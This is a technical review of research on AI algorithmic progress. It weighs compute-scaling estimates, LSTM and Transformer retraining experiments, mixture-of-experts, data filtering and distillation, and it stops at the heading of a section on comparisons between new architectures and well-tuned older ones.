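| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
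| Ho and colleagues, 2025, Llama families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Same paper, matching models of similar capability | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Same paper, ordinary regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, 2025, median | 16-fold | 2 to 200 (for an overall guess of 20-fold) |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are confidence intervals and others are the spread between separate estimates. Matching models directly can give absurd results over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, in a year.

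Comparisons over a longer period are more useful. The Epoch AI post compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both used about the same training compute, but the newer model does much better on MMLU. The post uses the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much more compute the older approach would have needed to match it. The result is an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year, or roughly 30- to 3,000-fold over five years. Because the two models used almost equal compute, the comparison is good evidence that something else improved a great deal, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from better data or from training on the outputs of stronger models.

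The post's author guesses that the overall rate is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The author also tried to account for post-training in this estimate.

### How the estimates could be wrong

The formula in the 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is implausible, and that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work, which can bias the estimates in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also do the largest training runs, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. But developers with better methods might not need such large runs to beat their competitors.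 Small runs would then perform surprisingly well, and the regression would underestimate the effect of compute and overestimate algorithmic progress.

Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. In the simulations, data efficiency truly improved by 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, so they are an illustration of the possible bias rather than an estimate of its size.

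There is some evidence that the real bias makes progress look too fast. In controlled experiments, which hold the method fixed, the exponent for data is around 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. With a growth rate nine times slower, an estimated 3-fold yearly gain would become a gain of only about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset.

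The later studies address part of the problem. Mertens and colleagues give each major developer its own term, which controls for any lasting advantage a company has. This does not help if a company gives its flagship model both the most compute and the best data. The Rosetta Stone paper addresses the problem more directly by using model families that share a recipe, but this leaves only three families of four models each.

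The compute figures are another source of error. Companies often keep the sizes of their models and datasets secret, so Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for 16 models, including some of the most important. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, compute contributed about 2.1 rather than 2.9 to its improvement in log-odds, and the model was less inefficient than it seemed.

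The team repeated the analysis without those 16 models, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best model at the end. It used about 80 times as much compute as Llama 2. The two models' scores imply an increase of about 1.8 in the log-odds, of which compute contributes 1.5. The published table gives the total as 2.5, which fits neither the scores nor the listed contributions. Compute is still the largest contributor, but its contribution no longer exceeds the total improvement.

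Post-training is a bigger gap, because none of the estimates fully captures what reinforcement learning adds, and there is little public information on how much compute companies spend on it. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because their data did not cover the compute such models use while answering. Including them reduced the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, although compute remained the largest factor. Their sample ends in March 2025, and in the Rosetta Stone data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The 80–90% figure therefore describes an approach to building models that developers were already replacing.

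### Why compute can get most of the credit while algorithms improve quickly

Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by efficiency. Each factor's share of the credit therefore depends on how fast it grew relative to the other. In the 809-model study, compute grew 5,000-fold and shared efficiency 7.5-fold. Their base-10 logarithms are 3.7 and 0.88, so compute accounts for about 81% of the combined growth on a log scale. Efficiency still grew quickly, by about 3.5-fold a year over the roughly 1.6 years between the midpoints of the first and last periods. That rate is slightly above the central estimate from 2024.

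Compute's share was so large because compute grew unusually fast between the two models being compared. It rose 5,000-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 (July 2023) and GPT-4.5 (February 2025), which is more than 200-fold a year. The usual figure for notable models is about 4-fold. The main reason for the difference is that Llama 2 was the best model in the sample but not in the world, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier. If compute had grown 4.1-fold a year, it would have risen only about 9-fold in 19 months. With the same 7.5-fold gain in efficiency, its share would have been about 53%.

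If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the same calculation for the other estimates puts its share at 56% when efficiency grows 3-fold, 44% when it grows 6-fold and 38% when it grows 10-fold. The Rosetta Stone figures give a similar result. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that about 0.3 of those units (range 0.1 to 0.5) would have come without any increase in training compute.

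This makes it hard to argue that compute alone produced nearly all the progress. But the claim about inputs also covers data and engineering, and these studies count better data as an efficiency gain, so the claim could be right even if compute accounts for only half the progress.

The relative importance of compute also depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants the best possible model will use every improvement in efficiency and then spend more on compute, so compute dominates the comparison almost by construction. If the goal is a fixed level of performance at the lowest cost, the developer will use the same improvements to spend less, and methods and data dominate.

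None of these calculations shows what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because compute grew throughout the years the studies cover and their data contain no example of algorithmic progress without that growth. Most of the formulas also assume that every improvement is scale-invariant, which the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues call into question. Mertens and colleagues checked whether compute had become more valuable over time. Their estimate of how much a tenfold increase in compute adds to the log-odds rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the uncertainty is large enough that the result is compatible with no change.

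## Retraining old and new architectures side by side

Statistics on published models cannot show how well an old architecture would perform with modern amounts of compute, because developers had dropped the LSTM in favour of the Transformer by the time training runs grew large. Researchers can get the missing data by training both designs themselves, at least at small sizes. Because they choose how much compute to use, they also avoid the selection bias that Whitfill described.

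### How an LSTM and a Transformer process text

An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads a passage one token at a time and keeps a running summary in a fixed-length list of numbers. At each token, learned functions called gates set how much of the old summary to erase, how much of the new token to add, and how much of the result to pass on. The 500th token can affect the prediction after the 1,000th only if the summary preserves it through 500 updates. Each update uses the result of the previous one, so the updates have to happen in order.

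Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, did away with the running summary. In their Transformer, each token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. A language model compares the token's query with its own key and those of all earlier tokens, turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

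Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the whole passage, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Attention connects any two tokens in one step. The calculation is a few large matrix multiplications, and graphics chips can do many parts of each one at the same time. For a passage of n tokens, an LSTM layer needs n sequential steps during training, while an attention layer needs a small fixed number, but the number of comparisons in attention grows with n².

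Experiments that measure compute by counting arithmetic operations miss this benefit, because they compare how much networks learn per operation and ignore the time chips are idle. The gains below therefore probably understate what the Transformer saved in practice.

### Undoing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one. They then measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest every version could reach.

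| Modern component | Alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, the function applied to the sums | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Other schedules | under 1.05 |

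Gundlach and colleagues then built a "Retro Transformer", close to the 2017 design, by reverting everything in this list except the optimizer. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times. When they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. They compare measuring each gain separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than it did in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

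The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction, so the exact size of the overlap is uncertain. By either estimate, several years of well-known refinements to the Transformer made these small models less than three times as efficient.

### A gap that grows with compute

For the main experiment, Gundlach and colleagues trained the Modern Transformer, the Retro Transformer and the LSTM at a range of sizes, from 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the Transformers. They trained all three on the same web text, split into tokens the same way, and searched for learning rates separately for each. The LSTM had a single layer and took most of its settings from a strong recipe published just before the Transformer. The one large change to that recipe was to switch off dropout, which guards against memorising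 small datasets. In a test on a small LSTM, this lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

Power laws fitted to each design, after subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, have exponents of 0.093 for the Modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 19% for either Transformer and by 14% for the LSTM. The Modern Transformer's compute gain over the LSTM rises from 7.9 times at a loss of 5.3 to 29 times at a loss of 4.4. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles this gain, according to the formula for scale-dependent gains.

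Droppo and Elibol (2021) had found the same pattern in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, using networks that predict the next moments of recorded speech. Their exponents were 0.197 for the Transformer and 0.167 for the LSTM, and the LSTM was better at the smallest sizes. Two teams found a steeper curve for the Transformer on very different data, so the difference is less likely to be an accident of one setup.

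Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to roughly 10^22 FLOP, their estimate for notable models in 2023. The gain over the LSTM at that scale has three parts:

| Change | Extrapolated gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Kaplan's split of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88% of the total. The third figure includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts layers, which the team took from other studies, so the refinements they tested themselves contribute only about 1.3. (The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930. Many commentaries quote that number, and so does the conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues.)

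The total is about a sixth of the 22,000-fold gain that the statistical study by Ho and colleagues implies for the same period. Better data, better tokenizers and many small untested improvements could account for the difference, or the statistical estimate may be too high. The gap is wider for the Transformer's share of algorithmic progress, which Ho and colleagues put at about 20% on a logarithmic scale, compared with 72% in the table above. Most of the steady yearly progress in the statistics could then be the growing advantage of the Transformer, a single old invention, which would explain why the measured rate depends so heavily on the baseline.

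### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest of these training runs used about 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 depends on extending the curves to about 100,000 times more compute. Near the scale of the experiments, the gap was at most 29-fold. The curves are also nearly flat at large scales, so a slight bend in either one would greatly change any estimate of equivalent compute. At 10^22 FLOP, the fitted curves put a Transformer's loss at about 2.7 and an LSTM's at about 3.2, and the LSTM would need over a thousand times more compute to match the Transformer. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it.

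The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. The team found little published work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. They tried two layers and got worse results than with one, but nobody knows what the best LSTM would look like at 10^22 FLOP. Training also traced the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens, while the Transformer could learn from links across the whole 128-token passage. The short passages probably helped the LSTM, because Kaplan and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage lies in the later tokens of a passage. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change the slopes, as happened with SGD, which researchers long thought was a poor optimizer for Transformers until others found settings that make it almost as good as Adam.

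A newer kind of LSTM shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of baseline. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares Transformers with the xLSTM, which keeps a running summary but can process a passage in parallel during training. The team includes Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, and has ties to the company NXAI. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using the same recipe for both designs. The xLSTM had a lower loss for the same compute across the whole range, from about 3 × 10^18 to 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Its way of combining tokens takes fewer operations than attention, so the same compute can train a larger network.

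The 352-fold gain therefore measures the Transformer's advantage over one older LSTM, not the advantage of attention over recurrence in general. This doesn't make architecture less important, because the xLSTM is itself a new architecture and borrows the Transformer's pattern of alternating layers.

The experiments also don't test the effects of data or post-training. Every model learned from the same collection of web text, and the only measure was loss on that text. The experiments therefore don't show whether better data or reinforcement learning contributed more to the abilities users care about.

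### Other methods that depend on scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts well-known innovations into "compute-independent" and "compute-dependent", which roughly correspond to scale-invariant and scale-dependent. It classes the Transformer, mixture-of-experts layers and two more efficient forms of attention as compute-dependent.

One estimate, based on the training compute reported in the original Transformer paper, is that switching to the Transformer helped as much as using 20 to 50 times as much compute. That is probably too high, because it compares the Transformer with groups of convolutional networks that translated together, and each group took about eight times as much compute to train as a single network. The same paper includes a fairer comparison, with Google's LSTM-based translator, GNMT. For English to German, the smaller Transformer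 scored higher than a single GNMT model (27.3 against 24.6 on a standard measure of translation quality) with a seventh of the training compute.

Sanderson and colleagues also trained small language models for 50,000 steps each, at two sizes:

| Change to the baseline | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
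| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The less compute-intensive forms of attention, in the last two rows, made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger one, as the team expected of compute-dependent methods. But the combined gain from the methods the team labeled compute-independent fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, so the label fits them poorly. The published losses also conflict with the last row. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.42 against 3.54), which by the team's definition should mean a gain of at least 1. With only two model sizes and these inconsistencies, the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

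Counting operations can miss engineering improvements. FlashAttention performs the same attention calculation but moves less data in and out of the chip's slow memory. In the larger model, its compute-equivalent gain was 1.00, meaning no gain, yet it cut training time from 484 minutes to 320.

The evidence on mixture-of-experts layers is much better. These layers send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts, so a network can have far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. A 2022 study by Clark and colleagues concluded that this advantage disappears in large models. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues attributed that result to the study's training every model on the same 130 billion tokens, regardless of size. When they let the amount of text grow with the model and made the experts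 smaller, the advantage grew with compute. They estimate a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a more than 40-fold gain beyond 10^25, though the second figure is extrapolated far beyond the range of their experiments.

For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. They too found a gain that grew with compute, and predicted that it would exceed sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP. They tested the prediction by training on one trillion tokens of text. A model that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token slightly outperformed an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters, using about a seventh of the compute. This is the strongest evidence here that the gain depends on scale, because the team checked its extrapolation with a large training run.

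Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, also found savings that rise with model size and with the number of experts. But all the experts have to fit in memory, even those that a given token doesn't use. For a model that must run on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, they calculate that 16 experts is best with 10^21 FLOP of training compute, while a single expert, meaning an ordinary network, is best with 10^23. The method's benefit therefore depends on the hardware as well as the amount of training compute.

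The growth is slow in any case. A rise from 20 to 40 over five orders of magnitude of compute is about 15% per tenfold increase, and the formula fitted by Tian and colleagues implies roughly 25%, compared with about 90% for the Transformer's gain over the LSTM. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives the same exponents for these models as for ordinary ones, if size is measured by the parameters used for each token. On that account, extra experts mainly lower the curve without making it steeper, and the rising gains may partly reflect the range of sizes tested.

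Forethought argues that Gundlach and colleagues understate their case by treating mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2. Using 7 instead would raise the total from 3,360 to about 12,000, of which 97% would be scale-dependent on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues reply that the better recipes came after the period they studied.

### Few large ideas, and one of them an architecture

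These results support the input claim in two ways. First, most refinements to the Transformer published since 2017 save little training compute, even combined. Second, most of the Transformer's estimated advantage in 2023 appeared only because developers kept increasing compute. At the scale of the experiments, the advantage was equivalent to perhaps 29 times the compute, and the rest of the gain required no further idea. The online essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* interprets the evidence the same way, as a gain from the Transformer plus "maybe 10×" from changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018.

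However, the most important change was the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, which was not an input. Developers who had bought the same chips but kept the LSTM would have improved more slowly as they added compute. By the extrapolation, they would have needed more than 10^25 FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 10^22. Even if the true figure is ten times smaller, it is hard to describe that as progress from compute, data and engineering alone. The gain is measured per operation, so it excludes the Transformer's better use of parallel chips, which a defender of the input claim could call its main merit and count as engineering.

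The experiments are also evidence against the search claim. Although the Transformer's advantage depends on scale, recognising it did not require a huge training run. The Transformer was already ahead in models of a few million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues measured its steeper slope in three days on eight graphics chips. Vaswani and colleagues trained the smaller of their record-setting translation models in 12 hours on one machine with eight chips. These figures cover only final runs, and a decisive small test is easier to design when the answer is known. Still, they suggest that compute for testing was not the main obstacle to finding the decade's most valuable method.

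## Separating better data from better models

The retraining experiments left open how much progress came from choosing better text. Epoch AI illustrates the problem with OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Both are Transformers, and their designs look fairly similar, although DeepSeek-V3 has mixture-of-experts layers, a different form of attention and a different way of encoding word order. Yet if efficiency grows tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2.

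Those changes can't plausibly be worth a factor of a million. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM can't explain any of that factor, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. Generous estimates from the experiments so far are factors of 20 for mixture-of-experts layers, 7 for Chinchilla's split of compute and 2.7 for the smaller refinements. Together they multiply to about 380, which leaves a factor of more than 2,600 unexplained.

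Tenfold a year may be too high. Threefold a year, the central estimate by Ho and colleagues in 2024, would give a factor of only about 730 over six years. But they measured loss, and cleaner or more educational training text does little to lower a model's loss on a fixed collection of ordinary text. It helps much more with exam questions. Researchers who use test scores should therefore find faster progress, and they will attribute some of it to algorithms although it came from data.

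### The argument for data

In August 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued for dividing progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of treating everything except compute as algorithms. One of his examples is Qwen3, a Chinese model that performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 with almost the same architecture and training setup. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages, but they now use heavily processed text, much of it generated by other models and aimed at the tasks they want the model to do well. Qwen3 also trained on more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better data, and Millidge presents his argument as a judgement from experience.

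He compares the result to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. A student who has practised exam questions for years will beat an equally able one who has never seen an exam. If much of the models' improvement comes from this kind of practice, test scores exaggerate their gains in general ability. Epoch AI accepts that this should lower estimates of progress, but only slightly, because models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

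AI developers spend heavily on data, though less than they spend on compute. Surge AI, which sells data written and labelled by people, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, and Epoch AI puts data spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions. Some of this money goes to reinforcement-learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model can practise. The spending shows what developers expected from the data, but it doesn't measure how much the data improved their models.

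Millidge proposed a direct test: train models with an old recipe and a new one, each on both old and new data, using the same compute every time. He expected the data to matter much more than the recipe.

### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new text

To separate better data from better models, a September 2026 experiment used one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published its full training method. The oldest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick out web pages likely to improve a model. The experimenters looked for the best model size at each of five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on OLMES,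 a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 recipe to OLMo-2 recipe | 3.7 |
| OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb | 12.0 |
| Both together | about 15 |

The data gain was 3.24 times the model gain. The experimenters also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The sum of one number for the recipe and one for the text accounted for 88% of the variance in scores, so they concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent.

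The combined gain makes it doubtful that the gains from the new recipe and the new text are independent. Independent gains of 3.7-fold from the recipe and 12.0-fold from the text should multiply to about 44-fold, but the published rate of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only 15-fold over six years. If both separate gains start from the 2019 versions, a developer who already has the new text gains only about 1.25-fold from the new recipe. The 88% figure is compatible with this overlap, because a simple sum can still fit well if the choice of text causes most of the variation in scores. The separate figures should not be multiplied, as with those for the components that Gundlach and colleagues removed one at a time.

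Whether one collection of data is better than another also depends on the test. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse on OLMES than the older and much smaller OpenWebText. OLMES consists mostly of questions in ordinary English, so learning to read patents does little to raise a model's score. The collections might have ranked quite differently on a coding test.

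The experimenters noted limits on how far their result extends. Small models have little room for what they learn, so they gain the most from having useless text removed. Much of the work on models since 2019 was meant to make large training runs possible by keeping them stable or fitting them into memory, and that work has almost no benefit at 10^19 FLOP. The experimenters did not test text written by models, newly collected human expertise or reinforcement learning. Most of the newer datasets were selected from the same archive of web pages.

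Some evidence comes from larger runs. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, about 5,000 times the largest budget above. He cites Nvidia results at the same scale, where changing the text raised the average score on ten tests by 3 to 7 points. His own architectural improvement, a layer that mixes information between neighbouring tokens, added 0.8 points on a similar set of 13 tests. A model with this layer also matched the old model's MMLU score with about 28% less text, equivalent to a 1.4-fold compute gain.

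Careful tuning raised the score almost as much as the smaller of the two gains from better data. Allen-Zhu's ordinary Transformer scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's when trained on the same text with the same budget. He attributes the difference to searching for good learning rates.

### How researchers find better text

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic work on choosing text. It fixed the training recipe and varied only the data. It started from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran 416 experiments with models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The experiments compared ways of extracting text from web pages, removing duplicates and ranking what was left.

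The best ranking method was a simple classifier that looks at words and pairs of words. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text, and kept the top 10% of pages by its score. Asking a language model whether each page was useful worked less well. The choice of good examples mattered a great deal. Models scored 41.0 on the team's main set of tests when the examples were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, but only 35.7 when the examples came from Wikipedia.

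People's judgements of quality did not help much in choosing text. Adding Wikipedia, books and scientific papers to the filtered web pages slightly lowered the average score, but improved less carefully filtered collections.

The final 7-billion-parameter model scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. That ratio probably overstates the benefit of the data, because Llama 3 8B trained on so much text for its size that the last part added little. In a fairer comparison, with the same model size and training recipe, Li and colleagues got better results from 140 billion tokens of their own collection than from 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, an already carefully filtered collection of educational pages. Because the models were the same size, training on half the tokens took half the compute.

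Filtering also leaves less text to train on. The collection by Li and colleagues has 3.8 trillion tokens, while a model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion under the Chinchilla rule. A developer with enough compute to train such a model would have to repeat the best pages or include worse ones.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes this trade-off for models that learn from captioned images. With the smallest training budget, keeping only the top 10–20% of the data worked best. With up to 20 times more training, a looser filter worked better because the models learned less from repeated examples.

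In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared filtered text with unfiltered text. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, applied five standard filters to it, and trained models of different sizes until they reached the best loss on each version. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, most of the filtered versions gave a lower loss than the unfiltered text. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered text gave the lowest loss with enough training. Large models even benefited from extra documents with shuffled words, presumably because a scrambled sentence about Paris still links "Paris" with "France".

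Filtering therefore becomes less valuable as compute grows, whereas the Transformer's advantage increases. But extrapolating from samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that the whole of Common Crawl would beat one standard filtered version only at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. Filtering should remain useful for some time, though less so than small experiments suggest. They also mostly measured loss, and filtering may help more on tests.

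### Compute hidden in the data

Distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, can make a small model look remarkably efficient. In ordinary training, a model learns only which word came next. In the most similar form of distillation, the student learns the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word, so it learns more from each example. After "a cup of", the text might continue with "tea", while the teacher's probabilities also show that "coffee" was nearly as likely.

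DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, Google's language model BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. That is a 33-fold gain only if BERT's own training is left out. If training BERT took 100 units of compute, training BERT and one student took 103. With ten students, the total would be 130, or 13 per student, because they all share one teacher. These totals leave out the compute used to run the teacher.

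*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation with ordinary training, using teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. It counted the compute for training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always gives a lower loss for the same total compute. Distillation gives a lower loss only when the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. A better teacher can also produce a worse student, if its predictions are too hard for the student to imitate.

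Distillation therefore accounts for some of the efficiency gains that the statistical studies found at a fixed level of performance, because most of those studies don't count the teacher model's compute. It explains progress in the best models far less well, because frontier developers have no stronger model to copy. Epoch AI adds that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

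Developers also use models to write new training text or to rewrite existing pages. The collection behind Nvidia's gain of 3 to 7 points combined filtering with rewriting, so models contributed to that improvement too.

### A 600-fold cheaper GPT-2

Andrej Karpathy maintains nanochat, a small open project for training language models cheaply. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and that nanochat beat its score for about $73 in January 2026. Both models were scored on the main set of tests that Li and colleagues used. The cost of reaching GPT-2's score therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

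*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes, offers a rough guess at the causes:

| Source of the saving | Guessed factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Software optimized for the hardware | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| All together | 600 | 100% |

Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend, a 30% yearly improvement in computing per dollar. Byrnes chose the other figures to show that the total was consistent with his broader account, and says that he did not check them in detail and has never trained a language model. The table leaves out two more of his categories, methods for handling long passages and changes such as reinforcement learning that are hard to express as efficiency. These would hardly improve results on a test at GPT-2's level.

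The nanochat project's leaderboard gives one measured example. A change of dataset in March 2026 cut the time to reach GPT-2's score from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a 1.37-fold speedup. The three preceding entries, which changed the model and its training settings, together produced only a 1.10-fold speedup.

A disagreement in the comments on Byrnes's essay shows how hard it is to separate the causes without such a record. One reader noted that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of the compute, and took this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. He acknowledged that DeepMind might also have tuned its model better. The published information about the models is not enough to determine the cause.

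### Is choosing data an input or an insight?

The idea that data matters more than algorithms is older than today's language models. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* suggested that building good datasets might lead to breakthroughs ten times faster than working on algorithms alone. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* goes further and attributes all four big breakthroughs in language models to new sources of data.

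On this view, better data is something companies buy, like chips. They collect more of the web, pay experts to write examples, and spend compute on teacher models. Even filtering looks like ordinary engineering. Li and colleagues found their classifier by comparing many alternatives, and would not have chosen it based on a theory of learning or their own sense of good writing.

However, every filter in the comparison started from the same web pages and every model used the same compute, so only the rule for choosing pages changed. A rule that gets more from the same inputs is an algorithm by any ordinary definition, and somebody had to think of basing it on simple explanations instead of Wikipedia. Readers of Byrnes's essay make a similar point about machine-generated data. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned from games against itself. Few people would call those games a purchased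 input, since the new method produced them and they would have been useless without it.

It makes sense to count extra text and expert labour as inputs, and selection rules and ways of generating data as methods. On that division, the September 2026 experiment supports the input claim less than its headline suggests, because the later collections were mostly better selections from the same archive. The sceptics could answer that their claim always included "better data", but if that term covers every clever way of choosing text, the claim is true partly by definition. The same problem arises if "engineering" covers every change to the software.

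These methods took little compute to test. In Li and colleagues' work, training the smallest model once took 26 hours of chip time, while training the 7-billion-parameter model took 3,700. Across ten datasets, the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.84. This supports the sceptics' account of trial and error but not their claim that the trials had to use a lot of compute. AI systems could run many such tests, although small tests may lead them to choose filters that are too strict for the largest models, and selecting from the same web pages can bring only limited gains.

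## New architectures compared with well-tuned older ones

Researchers who propose a new architecture usually publish a table in which it beats an older one. The comparison is fair only if they tuned both equally well, and tuning can matter more than the design, as it did in Allen-Zhu's experiments. Since 2017, several teams have repeated published comparisons on more equal terms. Most of the gains shrank or disappeared, but a few of the largest held up.

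### How a false gain arises

A team may spend months tuning its own method, then run the older method once with default settings or copy its score from an earlier paper. That score may date from before training techniques improved. The new method then gets credit for the extra tuning, or for a newer training recipe that would have helped the old method just as much.

Chance can produce an apparent gain even without any tuning. Every run starts from different random weights and usually sees the data in a different order, so the same method gets slightly different scores. Suppose two identical methods have scores that vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A team trains its own method 50 times and reports the best run, but trains the older method only once. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 50 is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the "new"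 method appears to be 1.1 points better. It wins 50 times in 51, because the older method wins only if its single run is the best of all 51. If the team trains its method 1,000 times, the average false gain rises to 1.6 points.

Retraining the best-scoring model from new random weights exposes this error, because its score falls back towards the average. A gain from tuning remains after retraining, because the better settings do help. Researchers can tell whether the new architecture caused the gain only by tuning the older method as well.

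### Language models, image generators and image search

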